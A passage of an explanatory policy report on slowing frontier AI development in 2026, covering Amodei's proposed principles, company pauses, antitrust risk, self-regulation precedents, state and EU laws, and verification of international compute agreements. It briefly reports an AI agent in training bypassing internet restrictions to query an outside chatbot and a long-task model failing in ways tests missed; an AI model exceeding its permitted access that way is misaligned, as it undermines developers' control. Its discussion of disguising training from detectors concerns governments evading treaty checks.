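The shift makes the thresholds easier to accept, because a company with idle researchers and idle chips would press hard to end the slowdown. Covering staff as well as chips also closes a gap in compute rules, since good researchers can find more efficient methods with few chips. But a company can move people and chips back to frontier research fairly quickly. The AI Futures Project worries that if an international agreement collapsed, the compute diverted from capability research could be used to advance capabilities very rapidly.

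Much also depends on where the thresholds are set. AI companies have for years used models for routine research tasks, such as writing code to filter data, and a rule that banned all such uses would be hard to defend.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay places such jobs at one end of a spectrum. At the other end, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human intervention or understanding. He calls this full recursive self-improvement and thinks no company should attempt it. His proposed legislation would draw a line between the two with a waiting period. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describe all five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

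1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models. The authorities can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, except for safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
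5. The authorities can block the training or deployment of a model that passes certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei prefers the thresholds in the fifth principle to caps on compute, but he proposes no values and would let a qualified agency set them. Lambert's objection applies most strongly to this principle. thezvi worries about the first two principles because a company could easily game a risk report. He points out that Anthropic already has one framework written for a California law and another that it treats as the real one.

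The waiting period has also drawn criticism. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site, calculates that 60 to 90 days would be a large share of any American company's lead. This would be a strong objection if only one company had to wait. If the law made every American company wait, they would lose little ground to each other, although Chinese companies would gain on all of them. The article also quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder who thinks that rules for frontier companies let incumbents shut out competitors. The law would exempt small companies, but one that reached the frontier would have to meet all the requirements at once.

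Anthropic has adopted parts of the framework voluntarily. It has postponed pretraining to January, and it now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. It has moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. It has also begun requiring its most sensitive models to run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

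*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time the waits and the postponement would gain. The table also includes Dean and Larsen's rough estimate for a compute cap, the kind of rule Amodei would rather avoid.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
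| A 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it automates nearly all white-collar work |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |
| A 15% cap on compute for capability research from January 2027 | About a year before AI progress becomes explosive |

All these figures come from the AI Futures Project, which wants a much stronger slowdown than Amodei does. Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain. He assumes that the longer wait covers every small improvement, but Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by upgrading in small steps.

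The postponement has very little effect in this model because nearly all other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial", which may be true of Anthropic's commercial position even if not of the pace of AI.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company may make its promise of restraint conditional so that a reckless rival doesn't overtake it. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a company work out how fast it can advance safely with its current procedures and commit to going no faster. The commitment would lapse if keeping it meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

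In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar condition to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards its models need. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that this has happened, conclude that relaxing them doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

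In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Conditions like these can support cooperation, because companies are less likely to cheat if they expect their rivals to stop holding back in response. But a company should leave only after a confirmed breach, since leaving on a mistaken suspicion can prompt the other company to leave too. It also helps if the company explains publicly why it is leaving and what would make it return.

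If ordinary competition is enough to trigger a commitment's exit condition, every company can leave. Suppose two companies are level and each will pause only if it has a significant lead. Neither has one, so neither pauses, even if both would like to. By Amodei's estimate of the gaps between American companies, Anthropic would often be in this position. It postponed a training run anyway, so the policy doesn't prevent restraint, but a rival can't count on that restraint.

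OpenAI's condition is harder to trigger, but it only requires OpenAI to stay safer than the rival that let its standards slip, so one careless company could lead OpenAI to lower its own standards a long way. If other companies adopted the same clause, all their standards could fall to just above those of the most careless one. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the conditions are met. The clause would reassure rivals more if an outside reviewer had to confirm the facts first.

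The AI Futures Project sees some hope that companies could lower their risks step by step, each in response to the others, once they all trust the same risk assessments. The group calls this very fragile, because a single defector could send everyone back to racing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced companies in multiple countries to agree.

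### The pauses of August and September 2026

The companies did stop some of their work in the summer of 2026, without making it depend on what rivals did. On 20 July OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how the company had paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks, after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. Broader pauses came after the Hugging Face incident:

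| Company | What it paused | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, along with external cybersecurity evaluations | Several weeks for the environments |
| OpenAI, September | All other training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models | No end date announced |

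OpenAI gave its August dates in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The September pause was by far the broadest. According to the Press Trust of India, it followed an incident on 20 September in which an agent in training bypassed internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

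These pauses gave the companies time to fix particular problems but gave rivals little reason to slow down. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and shipped GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later, OpenAI published Pachocki's case for slowing down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Freedom Bunker reported that Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other on 22 September.

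No incident prompted Anthropic's November postponement, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports, and the company gave it a minimum length that a rival could match. But the two companies could get into legal trouble if they set the dates together. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that opponents could portray such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

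## Competition law and the enforcement of a shared standard

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, accusing them of making an illegal deal to slow AI development. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they want a court order against the alleged deal and treble damages, which are three times any loss they can prove.

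The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations between companies would need a narrow waiver of competition law. Two days later Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one, and the day after that its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead as proof of intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

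The suit looks far from certain to succeed, because rivals can reach the same view separately, and working together on safety doesn't necessarily mean agreeing on speed. But even a weak suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from talking to their rivals.

### Why slowing down together resembles a cartel

The suit relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, which forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever their effect. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight explains that the choice of test largely decides the case, because a good motive is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classes as a bare restriction of output.

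Suppose three companies agree not to release a stronger model before July. A cartel would want the same agreement, because it saves the companies the cost of racing to provide an improvement that customers would otherwise have had.

A safety standard sets requirements for a product and leaves each company free to meet them as quickly as it can. Courts are usually more tolerant of such standards than of agreements to slow down, since customers gain from knowing that a product is safe. Holland & Knight advises that a court would see a promise to fund safety research jointly, with each company still setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together.

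A shared test for dangerous biological knowledge is fairly easy to defend as a standard. A joint cap on research compute, or an agreed wait before companies use a new model for AI research, is much closer to a limit on output. The rules that would slow AI development most directly therefore also carry the most legal risk.

### The Supreme Court and the safety defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional rule that forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. Without deciding whether this was true, the Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that anyone who thinks competition itself is too dangerous in some industry has to persuade Congress rather than the courts.

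The usual case for an AI slowdown has much the same structure, since it rests on the claim that competition pushes companies to go faster than is safe. Companies could reply that their agreement is much narrower than a ban on discussing fees. They could also reply that safer AI is a better product, which is a benefit courts can weigh, but neither reply is sure to work.

Specialists disagree about how much of a problem this is. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collects short opinions from competition experts. One thought the 1978 decision arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. Most thought existing law could handle genuine safety work, but that official guidance would help.

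European law has a similar prohibition in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which expressly mentions agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. Unlike the carmakers' agreement, which held back a safer product, a pacing agreement would be meant to make products safer, but it would also restrict technical development.

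Article 101 does allow an agreement that improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts the companies no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The companies have to prove that their agreement meets all four conditions. A waiver from the US government wouldn't protect them in the EU, where fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

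### Lawful ways to coordinate

The safest route is for a government to make the rule. Companies that obey a law aren't agreeing with each other, and American courts generally protect their right to lobby together for one. The drawback is that legislation takes time.

Informal encouragement from officials doesn't exempt companies from US antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known of their scheme to support petrol prices and approved of it. The Supreme Court ruled that this gave them no immunity, because they hadn't followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it.

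Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, has promised a meeting to any frontier company with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He also pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about exchanging technical information on cyber threats. That precedent would help companies that want to share reports of model vulnerabilities or misuse, but it would help much less with an agreement on release dates.

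A letter or policy statement from the agencies reflects only how they intend to use their own powers. A court may find it persuasive, but private plaintiffs such as the four consumers can still sue. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to the newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*. One proposal before them would protect joint research by groups with a market share below 25%, which could easily exclude a group containing all the leading AI companies.

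Two existing statutes give cooperating companies some protection from antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the participants notify the government. The law firm Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for a pacing agreement. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Using it for a slowdown would require an administration that wants one. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than one would expect from the debate over a waiver.

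A new statutory exemption would give the strongest protection because it could also stop private suits. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill in July to exempt the sharing of threat information between AI companies from antitrust law. Even if the bill passed, its exemption would be too narrow to cover an agreement to limit the pace of AI development.

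### Amodei, Altman and the waiver

Amodei's call for government support, through mediated talks or waivers, is compatible with Altman's refusal to wait for it, because the two positions concern different actions. A company can delay its own model, hire more safety researchers or report a vulnerability without anyone's permission. The legal problem arises when it agrees with its rivals on how fast they may all advance.

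The boundary is less clear in practice. Companies may legally watch and respond to each other, so it isn't illegal in itself for OpenAI to independently decide to postpone a training run after Anthropic does. But a public promise to pause if others do can look like an offer, and a rival's public reply can look like acceptance. The plaintiffs read the September statements this way. Conditional promises, which would best reassure rivals, are therefore legally riskier than unconditional ones.

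Competition officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate collaboration on safety doesn't need one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He was responding to a request for more than the narrow waiver Amodei describes. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

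### Self-regulation without sanctions

Companies allowed to agree on a standard could still break it. In 1988, four years after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the American chemical industry's trade association launched a programme of self-regulation called Responsible Care. The association required members to adopt its codes on pollution and safety, but in the early years no outsiders checked compliance, and it didn't expel members that fell short.

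The management researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed well over a thousand chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants have to report to the US government. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, compared each plant's emissions with the norm for its size and line of business, and compared members of Responsible Care with other companies. Companies that polluted more were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. Membership apparently improved some companies' reputations without requiring them to behave better.

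Since companies chose whether to join, members may have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, while pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year.

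But the same two economists found in another study that Responsible Care cut industrial accidents by about 69%, perhaps because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. A voluntary AI standard might likewise do a fair amount to stop models from breaking into their developer's systems, which the developer wants to prevent anyway, but it would probably do much less to make a company give up a profitable lead.

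This is a problem for the "Race to the Top" that Amodei describes in his November essay. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says other companies then become much more interested in it. Recruitment may well spread practices that are cheap or popular with researchers. But Responsible Care also relied on reputation and peer pressure, and the program didn't reduce its members' pollution.

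### The nuclear operators' peer reviews

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects and grades each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other operators. It keeps the grades from the public, but the heads of the other companies learn them. A bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums, and operators must belong to INPO to get insurance from the industry's mutual insurer.

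INPO's other advantage is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can fine an operator or shut its plant. The importance of this threat is a central theme of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management for years, but the warnings had little effect until the commission closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the company's leadership so severely that it helped to force out senior managers.

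Responsible Care had no outside inspections, no grades that other chief executives saw and no insurer that responded to the results. Environmental regulators oversaw the chemical industry, but they enforced their own rules, not the association's codes.

INPO has no comparison group like the one King and Lenox used. American reactors became more reliable after 1979, but the government was tightening its own rules at the same time. Nuclear operators also had less to lose by sharing, because most were regional electricity monopolies and didn't compete for each other's customers. Frontier AI companies do compete for customers, but like nuclear operators, they could all face public anger and new restrictions after a disaster at one company.

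### What now stands behind AI standards

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
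2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The companies will also meet to set standards and best practices. According to the accord, turning the commitments into law may make sense later. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Trump called it morally binding, but it imposes no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). If a company publicly claimed to follow the accord and didn't, the FTC could perhaps treat the claim as deceptive, but a company that openly withdrew would face no penalty. The president's signature doesn't exempt the companies' meetings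 from the Sherman Act.

Laws in California, New York and the European Union have more force:

| | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Does it limit pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company, its board and an auditor | None | No |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A state office receives incident reports; the attorney general enforces the law | $1 million per violation | No |
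| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A new state office; the attorney general enforces the law | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
| EU AI Act, with powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only indirectly, by keeping a model off the EU market |

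California requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company's framework limited how fast it develops AI, exceeding that limit would break the law. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so rivals could not count on the limit staying in place.

New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill that would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law, negotiated with the governor, focuses on published safety plans and on reporting incidents within 72 hours. It does not limit how fast a company can develop models.

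The European Commission can order a company to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. These measures could cost the company a lot of revenue, but they don't stop it from training the model in the United States or using the model there to build the next one.

A fine deters a calculating company only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. If a company would gain $200 million by exceeding a speed limit and has a 50% chance of being fined, the fine would have to be more than $400 million. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover reaches $400 million for a company with a turnover of about $13.3 billion. Under California's law, the state would have to prove 400 separate violations to reach $400 million.

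### The bills before Congress

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The main proposal in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It covers only developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations in total to train a model, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

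The bill would require independent audits, continuing safety assessments and incident reports. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk". An order against internal use could directly affect the pace of development, which none of the state laws can do. But this is an emergency measure for an individual developer, and a company could advance at full speed for years without triggering it.

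Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't accepted her changes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her version would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement. It would also let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, whereas the original barred them from placing new obligations on developers in several areas. By late November she had published a summary of the changes but not the full text.

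Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from it. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill against models capable of recursive self-improvement, which would stay in force until federal safeguards were in place. Both bills would govern what companies may develop as well as what they must report.

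None of these bills is close to becoming law. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that fail to pass before this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

### Whether joint standards entrench the leading companies

Ferguson's "moat" refers to a long-standing worry about rules that an industry helps to write. Large companies can spread the cost of audits and paperwork over more revenue, and a standard based on their methods suits them better than a competitor with a different approach. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that smaller technology companies, regulators and lawmakers have raised this concern about a waiver. Aidan Gomez of Cohere made much the same objection to Amodei's plan.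 *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

Companies have abused safety standards before. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit learned that the National Fire Protection Association might approve plastic conduit for its model building code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where members rejected plastic conduit by four votes. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel companies couldn't escape antitrust liability by claiming they were trying to influence governments that adopt the code. The Court explained that private standards bodies need procedures that keep members with an economic interest from biasing the result.

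Supporters of AI standards can cite exemptions for smaller companies. The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold would exempt most developers, and California applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Like the exemption in Amodei's proposal, these thresholds help the few companies that are close to challenging the leaders less.

Another reply to the objection that a slowdown would entrench the leading companies is that a fixed ceiling on capability would restrict them the most. The objection applies much more strongly to a rule that requires a minimum interval between models. The effect on competition depends on which rule Congress or the companies choose, and the leading companies will probably prefer one that preserves their lead.

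If a public body set the limit, the companies would need neither an agreement with each other nor an exemption from competition law, which would address part of the objection. They could still lobby together for a limit that suits them, which the law generally allows.

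## Checking a slowdown between countries

The United States and China have no common regulator that could set a limit for both and punish a breach. Each would have to check on the other, directly or through an international body, and neither is likely to let the other place reviewers like METR's inside its laboratories. A reviewer with an employee's access might be able to copy a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, so a single theft could eliminate a country's lead.

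China doesn't give its own independent evaluators that kind of access either. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a company while it develops a model, the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Admitting foreign evaluators would be a much bigger step than admitting domestic ones. The hotline between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents wasn't yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two governments agree that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

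Proposals for checking a slowdown between countries start with AI chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that electricity has too many other uses to reveal much about AI, and that algorithms and data are easy to hide because they take up hardly any space. Thousands of chips are much harder to hide, and few factories can make them.

### What the checks have to establish

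Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, divide the task into verifying two claims. The first is that everything a country declares about its AI work is true and within the rules. The second is that the country isn't doing any other AI work, on either declared or hidden chips.

A country that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to get caught. If inspectors would catch 90% of breaches at declared data centres but only 20% at secret ones, the country will build a secret one and face a 20% chance of being caught. That is below the 32% needed to deter cheating in Gan's example, however good the checks at declared sites are.

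A government evading the checks is also far more capable than a company avoiding a regulator. Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a government may spend billions of dollars on evasion. It might also consider making its training 20% slower a small sacrifice to disguise it, while a company would hate to do so.

The table lists the main checks in the order a new agreement would probably introduce them. Most of the readiness times are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from late 2024, which assume strong political support.

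| Check | What it catches | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and a chip registry | Chips that don't match a country's own account | Locations and total capacity | Under a year |
| Production and sales records | Chips that a country received but didn't declare | Suppliers, customers and factory output | Feasible for new chips, hard for those already sold |
| Search for undeclared sites | Large hidden data centres | Little, if done from outside | Available now, but unreliable |
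| Inspections and cameras | Missing or swapped chips, hidden rooms | Layout and equipment | Inspections in under a year, joint control of the gates in under two |
| Checks on what chips are doing | Forbidden work on declared chips | From power use alone to full code, depending on the method | From under a year to five years |
| Re-running samples of training | False records | Models, data and code, unless specially protected | One to five years |
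| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Potentially any breach | Whatever staff know | Available now, with uncertain results |

### Declaring chips and tracing them from the factory

Each country would list the data centres that house its AI chips, how many chips each centre holds and who owns them, and would update the list whenever chips change hands. To verify the list, a rival government or an international agency would compare it with the records of chipmakers, shippers and buyers.

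Suppose those records show that 2 million advanced chips have entered a country. The country declares 1.85 million and can document the destruction of another 50,000. The other 100,000 may be in storage or running in a secret data centre. A gap of 5% isn't unusual in bookkeeping, but Baker and colleagues count even a few thousand chips running for several months as large-scale AI work.

Tracing new chips is easier because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, according to Scher and Thiergart. But a country with its own plants could under-report their output, so inspectors would also have to visit the plants and check that production matches capacity.

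If countries declare where their data centres are, a rival could use that information to bomb or sabotage them. Baker and colleagues think countries could accept this risk, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

### Searching for undeclared sites

Satellite images can show the construction of large buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. But it is hard to distinguish a data centre from other industrial buildings in these images, or to tell whether a data centre contains AI chips. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and probably only a small fraction contain AI chips.

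Scher and Thiergart think such searches might work if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips mattered. A country could hide the chips at smaller sites among ordinary computers, so for those sites they would rely on tracing the chips. Power-grid data, company accounts and the records of firms that sell cooling equipment could help narrow the search.

A country could also build data centers under water. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (September 2026), nobody had previously done serious research on whether outsiders could detect such a site. Baker and colleagues note that few companies know how to build one, so a country that hired them would have more people to keep quiet.

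### Inspecting declared sites

Inspectors can check a declared data centre by sampling its chips instead of counting every one. If a site declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are elsewhere, a random sample of 300 serial numbers has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99^300). If only 100 are missing, the chance falls to 26%.

A country might bring in chips from another site for the day of an inspection. Permanent cameras, jointly monitored gates and simultaneous inspections of several sites would make this difficult. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, compares buildings with their plans during construction to rule out hidden rooms. Inspectors could do the same at data centres.

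Scher and Thiergart are optimistic mainly because giving inspectors more access can make up for missing technology. They also suggest housing AI chips in fewer places, which would leave inspectors less to watch. Companies would still own the chips and could use them remotely. But counting chips shows only where they are, and a chip that serves customers can be switched to forbidden research the same day.

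### Finding out what the chips are doing

Training a model and answering a customer's question both consist of simple arithmetic, so the verifier has to tell them apart by other signs, such as how much the chips communicate. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, while a group of a few dozen to a few hundred chips can answer text questions almost independently of the rest.

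Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still serve customers but would be poor at training a large model together. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that this method could be ready within a year, but warned that the limits on connection speed might also block permitted work with images and video.

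A chip's electricity use is another sign of what it is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a trial in which a sensor clamped to a power cable recorded 23.4 hours of current to one advanced Nvidia chip. Kimpson trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work (answering queries and sitting idle) and had it flag anything that looked different. The chip then alternated between permitted work and short bursts of hidden training. The detector caught all 188 bursts that counted, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

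This was a small test with a tiny model, and the operator didn't adjust its methods to beat the detector. False alarms could also be a problem. At the same rate as in the test, 10,000 monitored chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. But that rate is based on one false alarm, which is very little evidence, and a verifier could ignore alarms that don't occur on many chips at once.

An operator can also sabotage the recordings of permitted work that the detector learns from. Kimpson found that mixing 90 seconds of training into about 28 minutes of the recordings that set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one kind of hidden training completely. It still detected ordinary training, so a verifier who tested it on that would think it was working.

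Two other trials from 2026, which Kimpson summarises, used detectors that learn from examples of training. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector identified training correctly 97% of the time, and Rahman and Tajdari's was right 98% of the time. When the operators disguised a light form of training by mixing it with other work, the detection rate fell to between 48% and 88% in the first trial and to 43% in the second. Gargiulo and Kulp raised theirs back to at least 98% by adding another test. These results suggest that operators will keep finding new ways to disguise training, and that detectors will need to keep improving, for as long as the agreement lasts.

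Devices that read the data passing between chips would reveal more than a power sensor would. But Baker and colleagues say the most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a whole cluster's traffic without relying on a processor that both sides trust. This would provide evidence about declared chips but none about hidden ones.

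The chips themselves could keep the most complete record by signing a log of everything they run. Existing chips probably aren't secure enough for this, because the country under inspection holds them and can take them apart. Nvidia shipped roughly 4 million data centre chips in 2023, and replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Re-running samples of recorded training

When a country is allowed some training, the verifier has to know which training took place. If the country keeps the checkpoints, data and settings from a run, the verifier can start from one checkpoint, repeat the next stretch of training and see whether the result is close enough to the next checkpoint.

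Checking a country's record of a run requires repeating only a small part of the run, as long as the country can't predict which part. If a tenth of the recorded stretches are false, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one false stretch.

A match shows that the country could have produced the model in the way it declared. A forger might still construct records that pass without doing the declared training, and Baker and colleagues consider the tests for detecting such forgeries unfinished. The records are also extremely sensitive because they contain everything needed to copy the model.

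Even accurate records of the declared work don't prove that the chips did nothing else. To check that, the verifier has to add up all the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done in the time. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that in theory needs 10^25 operations. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so they may perform 1.5 × 10^25. A country could claim to have repeated that many calculations and secretly use the extra 0.5 × 10^25 operations for something else.

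### Staff, defectors and spies

People working on a secret AI project may reveal it even if monitoring instruments miss it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. A secret project would need a similar team, along with people to run the data centre and deceive the inspectors.

Baker and colleagues propose anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular private meetings between staff and inspectors. Staff could see part of what their employer had declared, so they would recognise a lie. Interviews might also catch people who don't want to talk but can't keep their stories consistent. Inspectors would have to keep to an agreed list of questions, or the interviews would become a way of collecting secrets.

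All this is available now, but nobody knows how well it would work. A government can choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and an engineer in China who reports on the state takes a much greater risk than one who reports on a company in California. Automated AI research makes the problem worse because fewer people have to know about the work.

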